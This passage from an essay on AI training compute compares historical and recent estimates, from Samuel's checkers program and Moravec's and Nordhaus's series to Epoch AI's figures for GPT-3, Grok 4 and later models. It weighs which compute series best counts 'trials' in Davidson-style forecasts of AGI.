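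An addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had already used about ten older results to find a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. The AI winters, when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, are barely visible in its data. Because many old papers leave out details of the computers, OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for each system. Sevilla and colleagues calculated their interval assuming much smaller errors, of at most a factor of two either way. If OpenAI is right about the old papers, that interval is too narrow.

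### Samuel's checkers program by hand

Arthur Samuel's checkers program shows where such errors come from. It ran on an IBM 704 and learned by playing against itself and adjusting how it scored positions. In his 1959 paper Samuel wrote that it learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Taking the longer time and the 704's speed at floating-point addition gives

10 hours × 3,600 seconds × 12,000 FLOP per second = 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP.

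Epoch AI lists exactly this figure for the program in its current table of training runs, so it probably made the same calculation. A different choice would have been reasonable at each step.

| Step | Value used | Alternative | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | 10 hours | 8 hours | 20% lower |
| Speed | 12,000 FLOP per second | 40,000 instructions per second | 3.3 times higher |
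| Share of top speed achieved | 100% | 17%, OpenAI's usual assumption for ordinary processors | 6 times lower |

The lowest combination gives 6 × 10⁷ operations and the highest 1.4 × 10⁹, about 25 times as many. FLOP is also a doubtful unit here, because a checkers program spends most of its time moving and comparing symbols that stand for pieces. The estimate therefore measures how many FLOP the 704 could have done in ten hours. It also leaves out the versions that Samuel tried and abandoned.

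A 25-fold error matters less when one counts doublings. Training compute doubled about 49 times from Samuel's program to GPT-3. The error amounts to between four and five doublings, so it changes the count by less than a tenth.

LeCun's postal-code network of 1989 allows a better check, because the published description gives enough detail to count the operations directly. The network had 64,660 connections, and it went through its 7,291 training images 23 times. At six operations per connection per image, training took about

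6 × 64,660 × 7,291 × 23 = 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI's table lists 1.5 × 10¹², which is 23 times higher. To do that much in three days, LeCun's workstation would have needed to perform nearly 6 million FLOP per second. According to Moravec, widely available computers were only reaching 10 MIPS at that time, or about 3 million FLOP per second if each FLOP takes three instructions. The lower figure therefore looks more plausible. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and only a factor of 30 would cover this difference.

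### Why one record is flat and the other rises

A system's training compute is the machine's speed multiplied by its running time, and by the number of machines if there was more than one. Moravec's chart shows only speed. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line rises from roughly 7 × 10⁵ FLOP in 1960 to 8 × 10¹⁰ in 1990, an increase of more than 100,000-fold. An IBM 704 could have done the 1960 amount in about a minute. A 1 MIPS computer, at three instructions per FLOP, would have needed nearly three days for the 1990 amount. Speed accounts for less than a factor of 30 of that increase, and running time for a factor of about 4,000.

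Longer runs could not have kept the trend going much further, because a 1 MIPS computer running for a year completes only about 10¹³ FLOP. After 1990 researchers needed faster computers or more of them, and both became available.

The two records also cover different work. Moravec included AI and robotics programs of every kind, while Sevilla and colleagues counted only systems that learn. Their sample therefore leaves out most AI research between 1960 and 1990, which used rules and procedures that people had written and involved no training. Milestone systems are also unusual by definition, and several of the early ones came from researchers at IBM or Bell Laboratories, who had access to computers that a typical university group did not.

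Epoch AI has since added many more early systems to its data, and they bring the two records much closer together. These are the main systems that set a new record for training compute.

| Year | System | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network | 6.9 × 10⁵ |
| 1959 | Pandemonium, which learned to read Morse code | 6.0 × 10⁸ |
| 1960 | A later perceptron | 7.2 × 10⁸ |
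| 1987 | NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1989 | LeCun's postal-code network | 1.5 × 10¹² (perhaps 6.5 × 10¹⁰) |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon, a backgammon program | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 2000 | Neural language model from Montreal | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2007 | Language model trained on 1,500 processors | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The record for training compute doubled 23 times from 1960 to 2000, an average of once every 21 months, which is the same rate that Sevilla and colleagues found. But no system before 1987 used more training compute than the perceptron of 1960, so all 23 doublings came in the last 14 years of the period. A straight line fitted to a small sample hides this plateau, which lasted almost as long as Moravec's.

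Some of this plateau may be due to missing data, since the table has a compute estimate for only one system from the 1970s. Still, one would expect a shortage of large training runs if Moravec is right about the machines. The 21-month doubling time is best read as an average over the whole period and a poor guide to any one decade. It is adequate for a forecaster who needs only the total number of doublings, but one who starts the count in the middle of the period needs the actual dates, because a count from 1986 would include as many doublings as a count from 1960.

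The early end of the series is the least certain. Two perceptrons from the same laboratory, three years apart, differ by a factor of 1,000 in Epoch AI's table, so choosing one or the other as the starting point changes a forecaster's measure of growth by about ten doublings.

### The price of computation since the 1950s

Price-performance is the best documented of the early series, because manufacturers published prices and specifications even when researchers did not describe their experiments. Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of a computation fell. His rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69% a year means the price halves every year.

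| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985. Moravec's own compilation of 150 machines shows a similar total increase, with the computation a dollar buys rising a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Nordhaus's table of medians appears to contain a misprint. It puts the cost of a million units of computer power at $76 in the 1950s, three times the figure for the 1940s, but the growth rates in the next table match only if the figure was 76 cents.

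Nordhaus's rates add up to a fall in the cost of computation of between 10 and 11 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2006. Davidson used 11 for the whole period to 2020. But Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost kept falling rapidly after 2006 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Even if the cost halved only every three years after 2006, extending Nordhaus's series to 2020 would give two to five more doublings in computation per dollar than the 36.5 Davidson counted.

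The rate of improvement depends on what one measures. For 30 personal computers sold within a single year, performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one set of test programs and by 24% on another. From 1969 to 2004, official American price indexes for computers fell by about 19% a year, while Nordhaus's fell by about 51%. One reason is that the official indexes cover the whole machine, including parts that did not get cheaper as quickly as the processor. In late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809, and the processor inside it cost $218.

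Nordhaus also leaves out software, programming languages and network connections, all of which made a given amount of computation more useful to researchers. He assumes that a computer runs 2,000 hours a year, but one that trains networks day and night can run more than four times as long for the same purchase price. Large machines also cost more for the same work. An IBM supercomputer from 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell computer from 2004. Above all, a price series shows what a dollar could buy, but not how many dollars AI researchers had. Between 1960 and 1990, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100,000 at Nordhaus's rates while the typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, so a forecaster who used price alone would count about 17 doublings in computing power that the typical program never received.

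### Sources, coverage and likely error

| Source | Coverage | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, laboratory machines | Speed available to one AI program, 1950s to 2000 | Factor of 2 in the 1990s, perhaps 10 or more for the 1950s; no figures for users or running time |
| Nordhaus, prices and speeds | 253 devices from hand calculation to 2006 | Up to a factor of 3 for single machines before 1945; later, about 10 percentage points a year between tests |
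| OpenAI, older results | About ten learning systems before 2012 | Order of magnitude for each system |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 learning systems, 1952–2009 | Assumed factor of 2 for each system, probably too small; doubling time of 16 to 31 months |
| Epoch AI, current table | Notable learning systems from 1950 on, many without a compute estimate | Factor of 3 to 30 for each system; very few estimates for the 1970s |

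## Estimating training computation from 2010 to 2026

There are enough training runs after 2010 to fit a trend, but the largest are often the hardest to measure, because companies leave out details of their computers to keep them from competitors. Researchers in the 1960s also left out these details, in their case because few readers cared about them.

### Two ways to count

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. The first counts operations from the model's design. A dense language model uses all its weights on every token, so the method counts six operations per weight per token, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's older charts use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

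The factor of six is a shortcut, and it works less well on small models. The first transformer, from 2017, had 213 million weights and learned from about 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the computation layer by layer. Most of the difference comes from 62 million weights in tables that turn words into numbers, which the program looks up without multiplying anything. Such tables are a tiny part of GPT-3. The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 100 billion of them on each token, counting them all overstates its training compute tenfold.

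The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, is usually 30 to 50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, but did not state the utilisation or the number format. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and a format in which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

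Two conventions can change the totals. Epoch AI counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while some sources count them as one. It also counts operations on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers equally, although chips do the 16-bit ones much faster. Some of the growth since 2010 therefore comes from less precise arithmetic.

### How the trend was found

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The analysis used 15 systems. According to a passage that AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of computation for their time and came with enough information to estimate how much they used.

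Growth over the next few years fell well short of that rate. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, was the largest system in the analysis. At 3.4 months per doubling, the record would have grown about 550-fold by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Alex Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled.

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by fitting trends to a larger sample of 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. Their main estimate for the deep learning era is that training computation doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of about 4 to 9 months. The estimate varied with the starting date and the systems included.

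| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) | 4.4× |
| All | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) | 4.3× |
| All | 2016–2022 | 79 | 6.7 (4.9–10.0) | 3.5× |
| Regular-scale only | 2016–2022 | 60 | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) | 4.1× |
| Large-scale only | 2016–2022 | 19 | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) | 2.2× |

Dating the start of deep learning to 2010 or 2012 hardly changes the estimated growth rate. The choice of systems changes it much more, and that choice is partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Someone who counts the largest run, as Davidson does, would naturally look at the large-scale row, which has the slowest growth and the fewest systems.

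In 2024 Epoch AI replaced this division with a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if its training run was among the ten largest when it was released. By that definition, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year, because their exceptionally large training runs raise the start of the trend. Over ten years, growing 5.3-fold rather than 3.3-fold a year adds about seven doublings of compute.

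Epoch AI excluded the two programs because most of their computation went into simulating games to produce training data, which it considered unusual in modern machine learning. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that developers train language models on the models' own attempts at problems.

Training compute for language models alone grew even faster, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but it started far below that of the largest systems. After language models caught up in about 2020, the growth slowed to roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI also checked its preferred range of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The check is weaker than it looks because the range came from data that included GPT-4. A forecaster using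 only data from before GPT-3 would have chosen somewhere between three- and sevenfold a year.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Weights and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration, from secondhand reports |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and test scores |
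| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Statements by its developer, xAI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok-3 |

The middle three figures come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

Grok 4's place as the record holder rests on an uncertain estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million, but it calls xAI's public statements "often vague". According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting computation, an H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour with 16-bit numbers. Running at full speed for all those hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the published total implies a utilisation of 57%. At the usual 30 to 50%, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok-3 would keep the record.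 xAI may have run its chips unusually efficiently, or used numbers shorter than 16 bits for part of the work. The discrepancy hardly affects a count of doublings, because it is less than one doubling.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training computation doubled about 10.7 times in just over five years, growing 4.2-fold a year. Davidson's cautious assumption had led him to expect nearly the same number of doublings, 11, over the whole period from 2020 to 2036. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a slightly faster rate for frontier language models since 2020, fivefold a year (90% interval four- to sixfold), or one doubling every 5.2 months.

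There seems to be no public estimate in FLOP for any of the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. For Astra, the press report *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (Infobae, 2026) puts the run at 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, or 216 to 288 million chip-hours, close to the figure for Grok 4. The total depends on the chip. With H100s at 30 to 50% utilisation, it would be 2.3 to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, it would be roughly 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

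If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP when Astra came out in September 2026. Even the top of the range for Astra is well below that. Either growth in the largest run has slowed, or someone has completed a bigger run without disclosing it. Hardware for a bigger run existed. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. That is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Grok 4's total. But a company can use such a site for many smaller runs or for serving customers, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there.

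### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

*Trends in AI* also reports that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in training compute.

The growth in cost already includes the effect of longer runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5-fold annual growth in spending per day of training.

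| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.49× | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 20% |
| More spending per day of training | 2.5× | 56% |

The shares are approximate because the rates come from different periods. Chip performance per dollar also improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200. The cost figure is the least settled of the three. An older Epoch AI page, *Data on AI Models*, puts growth in spending on large models at only 2.4-fold a year. With the same improvement in chips, that would raise training compute 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

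Epoch AI breaks down the growth in training computation without using prices. For frontier models since 2018, it finds that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have improved by about a tenth each year, but only 22 models have usable data.

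Run length is the factor most likely to stop growing. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a run planned to last more than about nine months would achieve more if it started later and ran for less time. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in training computation would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers bought chips faster. The report on Astra suggests that runs may already have stopped getting longer, at least at OpenAI. If run length had grown 1.4-fold a year since GPT-4, a run in 2026 would have lasted about ten months, but Astra's reportedly lasted three or four.

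### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

All these figures best describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow it with a growing amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The usual formula can badly undercount the computation in this stage because it leaves out generating those attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per weight for each token, and learning from it takes another six. If a developer trains on every attempt once, each token takes eight operations per weight. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, each token it trains on takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26, more than four times the formula's six. Running the programs that check the answers takes additional computation.

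The corrected formula requires the number of attempts the model made and the number the developer kept, and companies rarely publish either. Estimates from chip-hours are also unreliable. A model writes its attempts one token after another, which leaves chips idle while data arrives from memory, so assuming the utilisation typical of pretraining probably overestimates the computation. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for the computation used in fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. Epoch AI decides what belongs there partly by how the developer describes the work, so two companies could do the same reinforcement learning and have it counted differently.

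Grok 4 shows how much this can matter. At the launch, xAI presented a slide that seemed to indicate that the model's reinforcement learning used as much computation as its pretraining. If the pretraining used as much as Grok 3's entire run, the total should be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the published estimate. But the published estimates for the two models differ by only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have to cover everything new in Grok 4. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the slide refers to something else.

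It has also become less obvious that a bigger pretraining run is a good use of money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Meanwhile, the leading companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said they want to be sure a method works before they commit to a long run. Estimates of the computation used in the largest run do not include those experiments.

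### How much error to allow

Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% interval according to what the developer disclosed.

| Kind of value | Example | Allowed error | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, or calculated from disclosed details | Inflection-2, whose developer announced 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Factor of 3 | 1.6 |
| Estimated with an important detail missing | MedBERT, with the chip and duration known but not the number format | Factor of 10 | 3.3 |
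| Guessed from secondhand reports or typical values | GPT-4 | Factor of 31 | 5 |

A factor of 3 is wider than a disclosed total needs, but it also has to cover runs where only the utilisation is unknown. A factor of 31 seems too wide for GPT-4, since it would allow anything from twice GPT-3's computation to more than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4 in the middle category. My estimate for Astra belongs in the last category, because the range given above covers only uncertainty about the type of chip, the duration and the utilisation, and the press report could also be wrong.

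When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to models whose training compute is known and finds the amount that would produce the new model's scores. On models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with errors of up to fivefold within the 90% interval. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true value, as expected for a model that used its computation unusually efficiently. It doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also use extra computation when they answer. Tests of whether computation improves performance should exclude estimates made this way, because the method already assumes that it does.

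These errors have little effect on the growth rate measured since the 1950s, but a large effect on the rate for the last few years. If the estimate for Grok 4 could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction and the one for GPT-3 is exact, record training computation grew between 2.7- and 6.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, or about 7 to 14 doublings in total.

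## Choosing which series to count

In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest computer available to any researcher. Hanson's suggestion to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers assumes that progress depends on the median computer. If it depends on the fastest one, Moravec needed to show how fast the best computers in AI were between 1960 and 1990.

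Moravec answered that only a few exceptional fields had supercomputers, which implies that the two measures hardly differed elsewhere. He wrote that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have increased the computing power of each of those sites a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's reasoning, progress should still speed up. A tenth of the funding shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much as before, equal to a little over three years of hardware progress at one doubling a year.

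### Firing researchers to buy computers

The first three columns below come from Moravec's staffing model, in which a project dismisses some researchers and buys faster computers for those who remain. The other two are calculated from his assumptions.

| Researchers | Power per researcher | AI arrives | Researcher-years until then | Power per researcher if the project spends its whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
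| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 20,000 | 1× |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 9,500 | 3× |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 2,125 | 15× |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 140 | 199× |

Moravec redistributed the computers but overlooked the money saved on salaries. If the project still spent its whole budget of $200 million a year, the three rounds of firing would bring the hardware forward by about 1.6, 3.9 and 7.6 years. That makes his case for hardware a little stronger, but it doesn't help with the discoveries, because ten people would have 140 researcher-years for work that took the full staff 20,000.

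The AI of year 14 would also run on a machine costing $10 million a year, and Moravec expected that most people could not afford it for several more years. Davidson's definition of AGI requires a system to cost no more than the human it replaces. In this model a human costs $100,000 a year, and a computer with the 100 million MIPS that AI needs falls to that price in year 20, however many researchers the project has fired. Buying bigger computers would therefore not bring forward AGI in Davidson's sense, unless the program became more efficient in the meantime.

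Hanson asked for a formula relating the rate of successful trials to the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Economists call this a production function. Given this function, the number of trials needed and the expected fall in hardware prices, one could work out the best research plan. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

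How much depends on the formula is easy to see from a simple one. Suppose the rate of successful trials is proportional to

*R*ᵃ × *M*¹⁻ᵃ,

where *R* is the number of researchers, *M* is their total computing power and *a* is the weight on people. If *a* is 0.5, keeping 125 researchers and spending everything else on computers cuts the rate roughly in half. If *a* is 0.1, the same policy raises it by about 43%. Neither man had an estimate of *a*. A forecaster who counts only computation has in effect set it to zero, and still has to decide whose computation goes into *M*.

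### How many doublings each series contains

Davidson's choice is closer to the maximum than to the median. He counts the largest training run as a measurable stand-in for all research compute. He also finds the hypothesis that the biggest run drives progress interesting in its own right. In an earlier draft, he defined a trial by a 1% change in the price of compute. He came to prefer the largest run because it reflects not only the price but also growth in developers' spending.

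The main historical candidates give very different totals (arithmetic).

| Series | Period | Doublings | Average per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, Davidson's inputs | 1956–2020 | About 59 | 9 |
| Price-performance, Davidson's inputs | 1956–2020 | About 37 | 6 |
| Milestone learning systems, trend of Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | About 33 | 6 |
| Typical AI researcher's machine, Moravec | 1960–1990 | Almost none | 0 |
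| The same machine | 1990–2000 | About 10 | 10 |

The 59 doublings start from what a dollar bought in 1956, which was about 6.5 × 10⁵ FLOP by Davidson's figures. That happens to be almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for the first perceptron, in 1957. The 33 doublings come from the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, which runs from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. This trend describes an average milestone rather than the record, and it stops before the rapid growth of the 2010s.

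Moravec's chart shows the typical researcher's computing power as flat between 1960 and 1990, so if a trial is a proportional increase in that power, there were almost no trials in those years. Thirty years in which thousands of people failed to build AGI would then hardly count as evidence that AGI is difficult. By 2000, a forecaster using this series would have seen about ten doublings fail. Another decade at the same rate would have doubled the total number of trials, so the forecaster would have expected a correspondingly good chance of success. A forecaster counting years since 1960 would have added only ten trials to the previous forty.

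Ignoring those decades is reasonable for someone who agrees with Moravec that no program could have become intelligent at 1 MIPS. It is much less reasonable for anyone who gives McCarthy's view some weight, because researchers spent those years trying ideas that failed. The series also leaves out how many programs people ran. Moravec's figures end around 2000, and a forecaster can't extend them to the present because a researcher who now rents a thousand chips for an afternoon has no typical machine.

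### Price without budgets

Counting price-performance assumes that AI progresses as computation gets cheap enough for more people to try more things. Moravec held a similar view. When a reader, David Villa, asked why nobody spent $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that a serious attempt would cost at least hundreds of millions. He contrasted the fast exponential growth of computer power over time with the "merely linear increases bought by money". He preferred to work patiently toward AI around 2020, since a crash project might bring it only a few years sooner.

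That was a sensible view in 1998, but training budgets later began to grow exponentially too. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and Grok 4 about $490 million, an increase of 6.7 doublings in five years. Training compute doubled 10.7 times over the same period, which leaves only about four doublings from getting more computation per dollar. A forecaster who counted only computation per dollar would have missed most of the growth.

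The price series has the best data. It also has an advantage over the largest run, whose size gives some information about how well AI is going, because developers raise their budgets partly when recent systems look promising, as Davidson notes when he considers a $100 billion run. The hermit of 1956 was not supposed to have that information. The general price of computation contained much less of it, at least until AI became a large share of the demand for chips.

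### The largest run in 2025

Davidson counts a trial only when someone trains a system with more compute than anyone has used before. OpenAI's 2025 releases are a good test of that rule. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before it, and Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would need 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

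The explanation is post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. In a round-number example from Epoch AI, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage under pressure from competitors.

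Under Davidson's rule, GPT-5 was not a trial. If a system smaller than the record holder can be the first AGI, this is a gap in the count, because it gives no chance of success to a model that advanced the state of the art. The gap is not limited to GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, or under 1.6 doublings, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or almost six doublings over the same period. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

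Epoch AI expected the interruption to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, further scaling would require a larger run overall, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The public figures are too imprecise to show whether it did. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, or 86 to 396 million chip-hours. The press figures for GPT-6 Astra give 216 to 288 million chip-hours, which is within that range, though Astra would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 if it ran on Nvidia's newer chips.

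A pause of a year or two barely affects a count of 59 doublings. It matters more for the forecast, which may cover only ten or fifteen years and perhaps a dozen doublings.

### All the compute used in research

Counting all the computation used in research and development assumes that AGI comes out of everything developers try, including small experiments and failed runs. This total is a better measure for 2025 than the largest training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 arrived in a year of much greater effort, even though its training run was smaller.

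Few companies publish such totals. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's for 2024 from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion covered only part of it. Assuming two years gives $2 billion of actual research spending and the total of $5 billion, while assuming four years would raise the total to $7 billion. The reports drew on documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

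Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
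| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends on its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Without those models the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

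These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people debug programs or wait between runs. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations instead of 9.6%. Forecasters usually count only the final run, which in either case is a small part of the computation that went into the model.

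The share of the total taken by final runs affects Davidson's count only if it changes, because he counts proportional increases. If final runs had always taken a tenth of the total, both series would contain the same number of doublings. Nobody knows what the share was in the 1960s, but if it had fallen from a half to a tenth since then, the total would have doubled only 2.3 more times than the largest run. The largest run is therefore an adequate proxy for the total over the long history.

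The two series diverge when growth stops. Davidson's ideal unit is a 1% increase in all the R&D compute used *to date*, which keeps rising as long as anyone does research. If annual R&D compute has been tripling and then stays level, the first level year still increases the cumulative total by 67%, or 0.7 of a doubling, and the second by 40%, or half a doubling. The largest run might not grow at all in those years, in which case a forecaster using it would add no probability of AGI, even though laboratories kept experimenting at full scale. For forecasts that include a slowdown, total R&D compute seems clearly better, even with poor data.

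### Compute that serves customers

OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on inference, the computation that runs finished models for users. That was about a quarter of its compute bill, and it excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Most inference is a bad measure of effort toward AGI, since answering a customer's question doesn't usually involve trying anything new. But inference has become harder to separate from training now that models learn from their own attempts at problems, because making those attempts is inference too.

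Counting research and customer service together can mislead badly when sales grow fast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an annual rate, its spending doubled 6.5 times in just over three years. Some of this growth is research and some is the cost of serving many more customers, but the total doesn't show how much is due to each. Demand may also pull chips away from research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold.

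### The world's stock of AI chips

A still broader measure is the total number of AI chips in the world. Using it assumes that the breakthrough could come from anyone with enough chips, so there is no need to judge which laboratories matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but the data cover only recent years. Before that, people bought many chips of the same kind to play video games, so even a complete sales record would be hard to interpret.

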